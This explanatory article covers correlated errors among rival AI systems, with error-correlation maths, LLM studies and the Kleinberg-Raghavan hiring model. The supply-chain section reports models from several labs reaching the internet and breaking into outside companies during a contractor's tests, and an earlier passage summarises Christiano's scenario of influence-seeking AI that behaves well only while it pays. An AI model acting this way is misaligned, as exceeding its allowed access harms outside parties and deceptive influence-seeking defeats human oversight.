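# Correlated failures among competing AI systems

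## What correlated failure means when AI systems compete

A correlated failure occurs when several systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The idea comes from farming and computer security. It now matters for AI because rival employers, lenders, traders and software companies rely on AI systems that may share blind spots. Whether shared mistakes do more damage than independent ones depends on how the parties compete and how much a mistake harms them.

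In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and then in two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed), one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. That April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a rare condition, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) reported that Perplexity, from a fourth company, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. Copilot gave its answer on 13 April, after the blog posts but before the first preprint, so that answer can't have been based on anything that looked like a scientific paper.

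Competing AI assistants have also made the same mistake about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters tested four assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). When journalists asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that it was Francis, and Copilot and Gemini gave the same answer to the Dutch outlets NOS and NPO. Francis had already died, and Leo XIV had replaced him (RNZ, 2025).

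Neither story establishes a correlation. To establish one, we would have to count how often each assistant is wrong, and how often they are wrong together, over a large set of questions.

### The main terms

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often in pursuit of a specified goal. Agents compete when they act for different parties and each party's payoff depends on what the other agents choose. Two trading programs at rival funds compete, but two spam filters on one company's mail server don't, because they act for the same party. Many competing agents in this field are selectors, meaning systems that rank or choose among candidates such as job applicants, borrowers, bids or answers.

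An error can be binary, as when a selector refuses a borrower who would have repaid, or numerical, as when a model values a flat £20,000 too high. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two systems' errors move together. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

A high ρ often comes from a common cause, which is one input, component, supplier or event that makes several systems fail together. The bixonimania posts were a shared input. A supplier can also be a common cause. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with one firm, Irregular, and that the labs pointed to a misconfiguration.

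Failures can also spread from one system to the next. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from failures with a common cause, though they discuss agents within a single organisation, not rivals. They use "monoculture collapse" for agents that fail together because they run on the same or similar models, and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce one another's mistakes as they exchange messages. Their hypothetical example of monoculture collapse is five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, that miss the same new scheme. The combined system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate because all five agree.

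Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that behave alike. It doesn't entail failure, since two lenders who license the same scoring model form a monoculture even in a year when the model makes no mistakes. Correlated failure can also occur without monoculture in the narrow sense of a single shared algorithm, because two models from different makers can both fail on a hard case.

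### From crops to computers to AI

A farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole crop to a single pathogen. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, applied this kind of biological argument to software. They granted that uniformity makes programs easier to move between machines, debug and maintain. But an attacker who can break into one machine can break into every machine with the same configuration. They proposed varying the details that users never see. They altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, to add a random amount of padding to each program's memory layout. This defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program and slowed the program negligibly. The altered program still did the same job for its user, so systems can be alike in ordinary use without sharing every weakness.

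*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, brought the argument to a wide public. It compared a mix of operating systems to the new strains of cotton that helped farmers against the boll weevil, as Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) reported. Its more useful point is that redundancy protects well against random faults, because another machine can take over when one breaks. But redundancy does little against an attack that can reach every copy, because they all have the same flaw. A spare helps against such an attack only if it is a different kind of machine.

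In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied the crop analogy to hiring and lending and argued that it understates the problem. With crops, the harm comes when an unexpected shock, such as a blight, exposes a weakness nobody had noticed. In their model, a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even in ordinary conditions.

Two years earlier, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had imagined a more drastic scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which society has handed much of its business, policing and administration to machine-learning systems. Some of these systems seek influence and behave well for as long as doing so helps them gain it. Eventually people could no longer recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". In such a failure, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to malfunction.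 This worsens the disturbance and exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in. These systems fail too, and frightened people add failures of their own.

The scenario combines a common cause with contagion. One crisis changes the incentives of every influence-seeking system at once, and each breakdown makes the next more likely. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, but he wrote that he didn't know how frequent it would be, and that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The post therefore describes a mechanism without estimating its probability. The contagion could also occur among ordinary brittle systems that don't seek influence.

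### Two systems that each fail on 5% of cases

If two selectors are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If their errors are identical, both are wrong on 5%.

For anything in between, write p for the failure rate of each system and β for the joint failure rate, the share of cases on which every system in the group is wrong. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each system's score then has variance p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is β − p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so

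β = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 2.6%.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both fail | Exactly one fails | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.75% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint failure more than ten times as frequent as it would be if the systems failed independently. Once one system has failed, the other fails 52.5% of the time, compared with 5% under independence. This is a concern for anyone who keeps the second system as a backup for the first. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety, where developers increasingly stack several imperfect protections in the hope that one will hold when another fails. How well this works depends on how correlated the protections' failures are.

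The last column moves the other way. Correlation doesn't add any failures; it piles the same number onto fewer cases. If a single failure is enough to do all the damage, identical systems are the safer pair. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), worked out a case in which one failure is enough, on the assumption that an infection which enters a company will spread to every machine inside. With independent chances of a first infection, the probability that at least one of y machines catches it is 1 − (1 − x)^y, where x is the chance for each machine. For a company with 5,000 machines, x need only reach about 1 in 7,200 for the odds of a company-wide infection to be even. (Likeness does its harm here at the later stage, by letting the infection spread.)

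With three or more systems, ρ no longer determines β. Suppose three selectors each fail on 5% of cases and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three might fail together on anywhere from 0.25% to 2.6% of cases, depending on how much the pairwise failures overlap. The rate of total failure can therefore differ tenfold between groups with the same average pairwise correlation, so β must be estimated separately, which is hard when joint failures are rare.

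### Why adding more systems stops helping

When errors are quantities, the usual remedy is to average. Suppose a lender takes the mean of N models' valuations of a flat. Each model's error has mean zero and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

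The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as the lender adds models. The term ρσ² doesn't contain N, so this part of the group's error, called the risk floor, remains however many models the lender adds.

One can express the same loss as a head count. Independent errors would give an average with variance σ²/N, so ask how many independent models would match the variance of the correlated group. The answer is the effective number of agents:

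N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Averaging ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces error only as much as averaging 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. If each model's error has a standard deviation of £20,000, the average of the ten has one of about £14,800, compared with £6,300 for ten independent models. Adding ninety more models would raise the effective number of independent models only to 1.98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

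The formula leaves out any constant bias the models share. If every model overvalues every flat by £5,000, averaging doesn't reduce that error, and ρ doesn't reflect it, because correlation depends only on how errors vary from case to case. The true floor is then higher than ρσ².

A lender with ten models can average their outputs, but ten rival lenders with one model each normally don't, so an applicant meets their decisions one at a time. A market price comes closer to an average because it combines the judgements of many traders, though it gives more weight to those who trade more. For most other contests, the joint failure rate is the better guide.

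### What competition changes

So far the two selectors could belong to anyone. To bring in the consequences of failure, let L₁ be the total loss when exactly one system fails and L₂ the total loss when both do. The expected loss per case is

2(p − β)L₁ + βL₂ = 2pL₁ + β(L₂ − 2L₁).

With p fixed, more correlation means a higher β, which raises the expected loss only if L₂ is greater than 2L₁, meaning that a joint failure does more harm than two separate failures. Suppose L₁ is 1 and the failure rate is still 5%. If L₂ is 2, the expected loss is 0.10 whatever the correlation, although more correlation makes losses rarer but larger, which may matter a good deal to a bank or an insurer. If L₂ is 10, the expected loss rises from 0.12 under independence to 0.31 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.50 for identical systems. If L₂ is only 1, because the first failure already does all the harm, the expected loss falls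 from about 0.10 under independence to 0.05 for identical systems.

In practice, the choice of system also changes the failure rate, p. A shared system may well be more accurate than the separate systems it replaces, and better accuracy can make up for some correlation. In the example where L₂ is 10, a shared system would have to cut the failure rate from 5% to below 1.2% to do better than two independent selectors.

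Discussions of AI monoculture often fail to separate two claims about competition. One is that competition makes systems more alike, which means a higher ρ and so a higher β. The other is that competition makes a given degree of similarity more harmful, which means a larger L₂ relative to L₁ even if the systems don't change. Either can be true without the other. Employers who all buy from the cheapest vendor end up with similar systems, but if each applicant applies to only one employer, a shared mistake does about as much harm as the same number of separate mistakes. Conversely, two funds that arrive at the same faulty model by accident, without competitive pressure, will still hurt each other when both have to sell the same asset on the same day. The bixonimania answers support neither claim, because the planted posts would presumably have got through just as well if one company had owned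 all four products.

The two claims also need different evidence. A researcher has to compare what firms choose with and without rivals to test whether competition makes their AI systems more alike. Testing whether competition worsens the effects of that similarity requires keeping the systems fixed and changing how they compete.

Competition can affect correlated failure in three ways. The most direct is through the choice of system. A firm may adopt the ranking its rival uses because that ranking is more accurate, but in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms that each make this rational choice can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their own judgement. The second is through the rules of the contest, such as whether a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, or whether a bidder gains anything by being right when its rivals are wrong. These rules set L₁ and L₂, and they can reward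 competitors for differing from their rivals as well as for matching them. The third is through feedback in a shared market, which researchers can study by running AI traders in a simulated one. The errors don't stay fixed in such a market, because a trader who acts on a mistaken forecast moves the price, which the other traders' systems take as an input.

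## Why separately built AI systems make the same mistakes

AI systems from different makers often resemble each other even before they compete, though competition can also push firms towards similar systems. They may share a base model, training data, a style of post-training (the tuning that turns a general text predictor into a usable assistant), the inputs they receive in use, or a supplier. It's hard to tell how much each of these matters, because developers seldom publish everything that went into a model, and because two unrelated systems can both fail on a question that is hard.

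### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. They used two public leaderboards that store each model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models from five companies rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of those 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

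Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, models picking at random would agree 12.7% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every Hugging Face pair agreed more often than they would by chance, as did 97.5% of the Helm pairs.

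The 60% is a share of the questions that both models missed, not of all their errors. If two models each missed 20% of the questions independently, both would miss 4%. If they picked the same wrong option every time within that 4%, their agreement rate would be 100%, but their error correlation ρ would be 0 because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. The overlap is still large on a stricter count in the same paper, which includes every question that at least one of the two models missed. On both leaderboards, a typical pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of these questions. Two independent models with 70% accuracy that picked at random among Helm's wrong options when they erred would do so on about 6%.

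On the résumés, a model's error is the difference between its rating and the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. That number is probably too high, because a human rater who was harsh on a particular résumé shifts both models' errors in the same direction, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

Shared wrong answers also distort evaluation. Developers often have one model grade another, and a grader that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same maker or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a grader can't mark a right answer as correct when it gets the question wrong.

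### Shared base models and shared makers

A base model is a general-purpose network, expensive to train, that its developer or others then adapt. Two firms that adapt the same base model start from the same weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned. Their systems inherit its gaps in knowledge and its habitual misreadings, except where each firm's own tuning corrects them.

Two of Meta's Llama models on Helm show how strong the inheritance can be. One handles images and text, and appears to be built on the other, a related text-only model. They chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, did so on 99.87% of their shared misses, which made up about 22% of the whole test. Palmyra's accuracy was 78%, so Text Unicorn must have missed nearly every question that Palmyra missed. Kim and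 colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two, and the product names don't suggest one. A buyer who used one model to check the other would have caught almost no errors.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models adds to its agreement when the other traits stay fixed. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on wrong answers, and a shared company added 6.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and on the résumés its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Two developers can use the same architecture but train their own weights, so the 7.6 points may understate the effect of sharing a base model's weights.

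These ties account for only a small part of the overlap. A typical Hugging Face pair that shared neither company nor architecture still gave the same wrong answer to 40% of the questions both models missed, about three times the chance rate. So buying from different vendors helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When the employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When they all used one model, 75% got none. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

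### Why more accurate models may err more alike

On Helm, higher accuracy increased agreement more than a shared maker did. The regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are both one standard deviation above average accuracy, compared with 60% for an average pair. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 percentage points, less than a shared architecture did. Kim and colleagues conclude that models may be making more similar errors as they improve, and cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues that found the same pattern with a different measure.

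One possible reason is that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that one model's internal codes for pieces of text can be translated into another's. If so, a strong model from a rival maker is a poor check on another model's mistakes, and it will become less useful for this as both improve.

But better models could also agree more on wrong answers because they rule out more of the wrong options. On a question with ten options, two weak models that guess among the nine wrong ones will agree 11% of the time. If two stronger models can each rule out the same seven wrong options and guess between the remaining two, they will agree 50% of the time, even if they are alike only in competence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish near misses from wild guesses.

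The set of questions that models both get wrong also changes as the models improve. They start answering the easy questions correctly, which leaves the hard or misleading ones. Questions whose official answer is wrong also remain, and two models that both give the true answer to one of these are scored as making the same mistake.

Undisclosed shared origins are another possible explanation. The Helm regression does not control for architecture because the makers of many of those models keep it secret. If the best models on Helm have undisclosed ancestors or data in common, the regression will attribute the effect of those shared origins to accuracy. The accuracy effect is much smaller on Hugging Face, where the regression does control for architecture. This is consistent with the explanation, though the two leaderboards also differ in other ways.

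The stricter count weakens the case further. Among all Hugging Face questions that at least one model missed, two models well above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than an average pair, and so did two models well below average. This means that on that leaderboard, models of similar skill made the same mistakes more often, whether strong or weak. Accuracy still made a difference on Helm, where strong pairs gave the same wrong answer about 8 points more often than the average pair and weak pairs about 1 point less often.

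Models from different makers make the same errors far more often than chance would predict, but it isn't established that improving the models makes their errors more alike. The newest models in the résumé test date from late 2024, and the result may not hold for the much stronger systems released since.

### Overlapping training data

Developers who train their own base models still draw on much of the same public text. If a misconception is common on the web, several models can learn it independently, and all of them will be weak on subjects that few people write about. Outdated text also causes shared errors. Any model that relied on text written before the spring of 2025 would name Francis as Pope.

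*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions, by choosing between a correct answer and an incorrect one. When two models answered the same questions separately, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.40.

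Begin and colleagues suggest that this reflects knowledge common to all such models. That's plausible, but they didn't vary the training data, so the correlation could also come from some questions being harder. They also concede that a test of popular misconceptions may show more correlation than other questions would. To isolate the effect of data, someone would have to train the same network on two separate bodies of text and compare the errors, which is expensive.

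### Similar post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference optimisation, raters mark the better answer in each pair, and the developer adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. Developers who reward the same qualities could push their models towards the same answers, and towards the same faults where the raters' preferences are mistaken. Those preferences could also affect how a model rates job applicants. Copies of a model can share faults such as overconfidence. The agents in Begin and colleagues' main experiment said they were 90 to 100% confident regardless of how often they were right.

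That experiment used a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is correct, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of that probability. Ten agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, started with $100 each and traded on 50 TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. Each question had three rounds of trading, in which the agents took turns in random order and saw the current price before acting. An agent bought shares only if its stated confidence was higher than the price of the answer it favoured, and it spent a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%. Gains and losses carried over, so agents that had been right earlier had more money to bet later.

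A formula set the prices. If traders hold x shares in answer A and y shares in answer B, then

price of A = e^(x/100) / (e^(x/100) + e^(y/100)).

With no shares sold, each answer costs 50 cents. An agent that is 95% confident in A will spend $45 of its $100, which raises the price of A to about 68 cents. The next agent will buy A only if it is more than 68% confident in it.

The errors of honest agents had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

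In Begin and colleagues' runs without a market, copies of one model answered separately, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. This suggests that the agents that could see the market price didn't become alike mainly by following one another. With the cross-model correlation of 0.40, ten agents from ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and to fewer if any shared a model.

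A market of ten copies of an agent was right on 67.6% of questions, and a single agent working alone was right on 70.2%. The margins of error are too wide to support Begin and colleagues' claim that the market fails to match one agent, since the market's accuracy could lie between 62.4% and 72.8% and the single agent's between 68.5% and 71.9%. A separate run of ten honest agents scored 68.0%. The paper also gives the same 67.6%, with the same margin, for a market in which one of the ten agents was told to bet against the truth, so it isn't clear which market the number describes. The results do support the claim that nine extra copies brought no detectable gain.

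The paper's title makes the stronger claim that preference optimisation *drives* the monoculture. To test this, Begin and colleagues used models that other groups had released both before and after that step.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

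Comparing a model with its own earlier version is a good way to isolate one training step. The Princeton result is the weakest of the three because 54.3% is close to chance on a test with two options, and a model that guesses will show little correlation with anything, a problem the Tulu results don't have.

But every ρ in the table is a correlation between copies of a single model, and that number depends heavily on how consistently the model answers. Suppose a copy gets question i wrong with probability q_i, independently of the other copies. The correlation between two copies' errors is then

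ρ = Var(q_i) / [q̄(1 − q̄)],

where q̄ is the average error rate and the variance runs over the questions. A model that has a 30% chance of error on every question gives ρ = 0. A model that always fails on the same 30% of questions gives ρ = 1. Both are right 70% of the time, and all that separates them is whether the model repeats itself.

A training step that makes a model more decisive will therefore raise ρ among its copies, even if it brings the model no closer to any rival's. Greater consistency alone can have a large effect. Begin and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised ρ from 0.54 to 0.85 and barely changed the accuracy. This change required no training and was larger than the one preference optimisation produced in either Tulu model.

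The design supports the narrower claim that preference optimisation makes copies of a given model fail together more often, which matters wherever rivals run the same model. The design doesn't show that preference optimisation makes Llama's errors more like Qwen's. Testing that would require measuring the correlation between the errors of two developers' models before and after the step. The correlation might rise, but it might also fall if each model repeated its own mistakes more consistently.

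### The same inputs

AI systems built with nothing in common can still make the same mistakes when they read the same document, search result or data feed. A false source misleads them all in the same way, as the bixonimania posts apparently did, and a missing source leaves them all guessing.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For each question, all three models received the same search results, up to ten, and had to settle the bet by deciding whether the event had happened. Kota used only markets that closed in May 2025 or later so that the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

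The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three models that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Kota's best voting scheme, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached 83.4%, one percentage point above the best single model.

These correlations are higher than the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different models, but the tasks and models differ too much for the gap to show how much the shared evidence contributed. Kota compared how the three models reason by giving them all the same search results, and had no second group that ran its own searches. Some of the errors will have come from unclear questions, because accuracy was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies.

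In another version of the experiment, the models read one another's answers and could revise their own, so errors could also spread from one system to the next. Accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model working alone. Kota attributes the drop to models that were wrong but confident and talked the others out of correct answers. Competitors rarely debate in this way, but their systems do read what rivals have published.

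### The same supplier

Rival developers also share suppliers. The clearest recent example is the series of breaches during cybersecurity tests by the contractor Irregular. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) identified the Meta model as Muse Spark and reported that Irregular's misconfiguration had given it access to the internet. In September, Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Gemini had entered three outside websites in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google was the fourth developer involved, after Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

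The four developers' cases seem to have one origin. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to a single test scenario, and OpenAI has said that Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment. Most of this relies on Irregular's own statements, however, and one critic of its account told The Record, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's better-known incident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, was separate.

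Irregular's mistake explains why the breaches came in a cluster, and the models' instructions may explain much of what they did next. Hamit reports that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, and that they treated the real systems they encountered as part of the exercise. Google likewise said that Gemini treated the websites as within the scope of its test. Four very different models could all have acted on the same false premise, so the incidents don't show that the models themselves share a flaw.

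We can't tell whether the models are alike in this respect without knowing how many ran in the faulty scenario and how many of those stayed within bounds, and neither number has been published. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 runs, but that total comes from a review of its cybersecurity evaluations in general.

Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because one fix works for every customer. Reuters reports that Irregular notified all the affected labs in late July. If the four developers had used four different testers, one misconfiguration would have affected only one developer, but each tester could have made a similar mistake.

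## How competing selectors come to share one ranking

Two employers can make the same mistakes because each buys the best ranking on the market. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of monoculture gives conditions under which two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates both buy the better ranking and are both worse off as a result.

### The model

Each candidate has the same value to both firms, but neither firm knows that value, so each relies on a ranking that may contain errors. A firm can produce a private ranking with accuracy θH, whose errors are independent of its rival's, or buy a ranking with accuracy θA from a vendor that gives every customer the same one. A higher θ tends to put a better candidate at the top, and the ranking approaches the true order as θ goes to infinity.

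Both firms know θH and θA when they choose. The hiring order is then random. The first firm takes the candidate at the top of its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer they get.

F(A) is the expected value of the first firm's hire if it uses the algorithm, and F(H) is the expected value if it ranks privately (H is for "human", since Kleinberg and Raghavan have human evaluators in mind). The second firm's expected value also depends on what the first firm chose, so S(H|A) is the expected value of the second firm's hire when it ranks privately and the first firm used the algorithm. S(A|A), S(A|H) and S(H|H) follow the same pattern. A firm is equally likely to go first or second, so its expected payoff is the average of the F and the S that apply to it.

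### Two conditions and a theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan call their first condition a preference for the first position. Draw two independent rankings of equal accuracy, r and s, and look only at the cases where they disagree about who should come first. The condition is that r's first candidate is still better, on average, than r's second:

E[r₁ − r₂ | r₁ ≠ s₁] > 0,

where r₁ and r₂ are the values of the candidates that r places first and second, and s₁ is the value of the one that s places first. This isn't obvious, because the disagreement is itself a sign that r may have its first candidate wrong. The condition is equivalent to saying that a firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with the one its rival has just used, if the two are equally accurate.

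The second condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that a firm hiring second with a private ranking does worse after a more accurate rival:

S(H|A) < S(H|H) whenever θA > θH.

The more accurate rival is more likely to have taken the best person.

The theorem says that if both conditions hold, then for any θH there is some θA > θH with two properties. Using the algorithm is strictly dominant, meaning that it pays better whatever the other firm does. And two firms that both use it make worse hires in total than two firms that both rank privately:

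F(A) + S(A|A) < F(H) + S(H|H).

If a firm's rival ranks privately, the firm does better by using the algorithm, which is more accurate and makes errors independent of the rival's. The rest of the proof therefore concerns the case where the rival has already adopted the algorithm. The firm then compares F(A) + S(A|A), which it gets by adopting too, with F(H) + S(H|A), which it gets by ranking privately.

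Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a private ranking. Then F(A) equals F(H), and by the first condition S(A|A) is less than S(H|A), so the firm prefers to rank privately. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers to adopt it. Both sums change smoothly with θA, so at some accuracy in between, θA*, the firm is indifferent:

F(A) + S(A|A) = F(H) + S(H|A).

The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms adopt. By the second condition, the right side is smaller than F(H) + S(H|H), the total when both rank privately. So at the point of indifference, joint adoption is worse than no adoption. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than θA*, each firm does strictly better by adopting, but the total under joint adoption is still lower than when both rank privately, because the totals change smoothly with accuracy.

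Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer because each driver takes the route that is quickest for them. Similarly, both firms would do better without the algorithm, but neither gains by giving it up alone.

### A worked example

In this example, three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are worth 10, 5 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of an ordering is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. The true order has weight 1, the two orderings with one misordered pair have weight q each, the two with two misordered pairs have weight q² each, and the complete reversal has weight q³. A lower q means a more accurate ranking, and q is 0.50 for private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm.

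The chances that Ana, Ben and Cleo come first are then in the ratio 1 : q : q². A private ranking puts Ana first 57.1% of the time, Ben 28.6% and Cleo 14.3%, so F(H) is 7.143. The algorithm puts Ana first 59.8% of the time, and F(A) is 7.358.

For the second firm, we have to ask who has gone and how well its list orders the two who remain. The results are S(H|H) = 5.272, S(H|A) = 5.146, S(A|H) = 5.408 and S(A|A) = 5. Averaging each F with the matching S gives the expected value of a firm's hire:

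| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 6.207 | 6.144 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.383 | 6.179 |

The firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it. It gets 6.383 instead of 6.207 if the rival doesn't, and 6.179 instead of 6.144 if the rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, in a prisoner's dilemma that leaves each with 6.179 instead of the 6.207 each would get if neither used it.

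The two firms together do best when only one of them uses the algorithm, which gives a combined 12.53, compared with 12.41 when both use private rankings and 12.36 when both use the algorithm. But the firm without the algorithm would get only 6.144, so it would soon adopt it too.

### Why a fresh ranking helps the second firm

The source of the loss can be seen when every ranking has the same accuracy, q = 0.50. A second firm that uses its rival's list gets the runner-up, who is worth 5 on average, because Ana and Cleo are equally likely to be second and their values average 5. With an independent list, the second firm gets 5.272 on average.

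In this example, the first firm's list and a fresh list are equally good at ordering the two remaining candidates if the first firm hired Ana or Cleo. They differ only if it hired Ben. A fresh list then puts Ana above Cleo 76.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the list that wrongly put Ben first. The list with Ben at the top needs only one more mistake to put Cleo above Ana. In a fresh list, Ben may well be between Ana and Cleo, and then Cleo ranks above Ana only if all three pairs are wrong.

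If the vendor instead gave each client a separate ranking, just as accurate as before (q = 0.46) but with independent errors, each firm would get 6.319. The algorithm's greater accuracy therefore adds 0.112 to what each firm gets, and sharing its mistakes subtracts 0.140.

Competition weakens a firm's incentive to share a ranking. If each firm hired from its own pool, adopting the algorithm would raise the value of its hire by 0.215. The gain falls to 0.176 when a rival hires from the same pool using a private ranking, and to 0.035 when that rival has already adopted the algorithm. Firms still converge on the algorithm because it is more accurate. Competition also makes sharing a ranking harmful, since two firms with separate pools could both use the algorithm and be better off.

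### How large the loss is

The loss in the example is 0.028 per firm, or just under half of one per cent, and it occurs only when q is between about 0.450 and 0.468. If q is higher, only one firm adopts the algorithm, because it isn't accurate enough for both to want it. If q is lower, both adopt and are better off than with private rankings. At q = 0.40, each gets 6.346.

The trap occurs only when the algorithm puts Ana first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The largest loss in that range is about 0.8%, at the lower end.

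Kleinberg and Raghavan report a larger loss, about 4%, for three candidates whose values are drawn from a range centred on zero and whose rankings contain normally distributed noise. Percentages like these depend on where zero is. If each of our candidates costs the firm 5 in wages, the firms keep 1.207 each with private rankings and 1.179 with the shared one, and the same 0.028 becomes a loss of 2.3%. If each candidate costs 6.19, private rankings leave a small profit and the shared algorithm turns it into a small loss. This is how Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which monoculture changes the sign of total welfare. (The model obliges firms to hire, even at a loss.)

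The result also depends on what kind of mistakes rankings make. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but that model ignores how far apart candidates are. A ranking is as likely to swap a brilliant candidate with the next one down as to swap two near-equals, so Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution. They also prove that the conditions hold in models that add normal or Laplace noise to each candidate's true value (Laplace noise has fatter tails), but only for three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, they found a case in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

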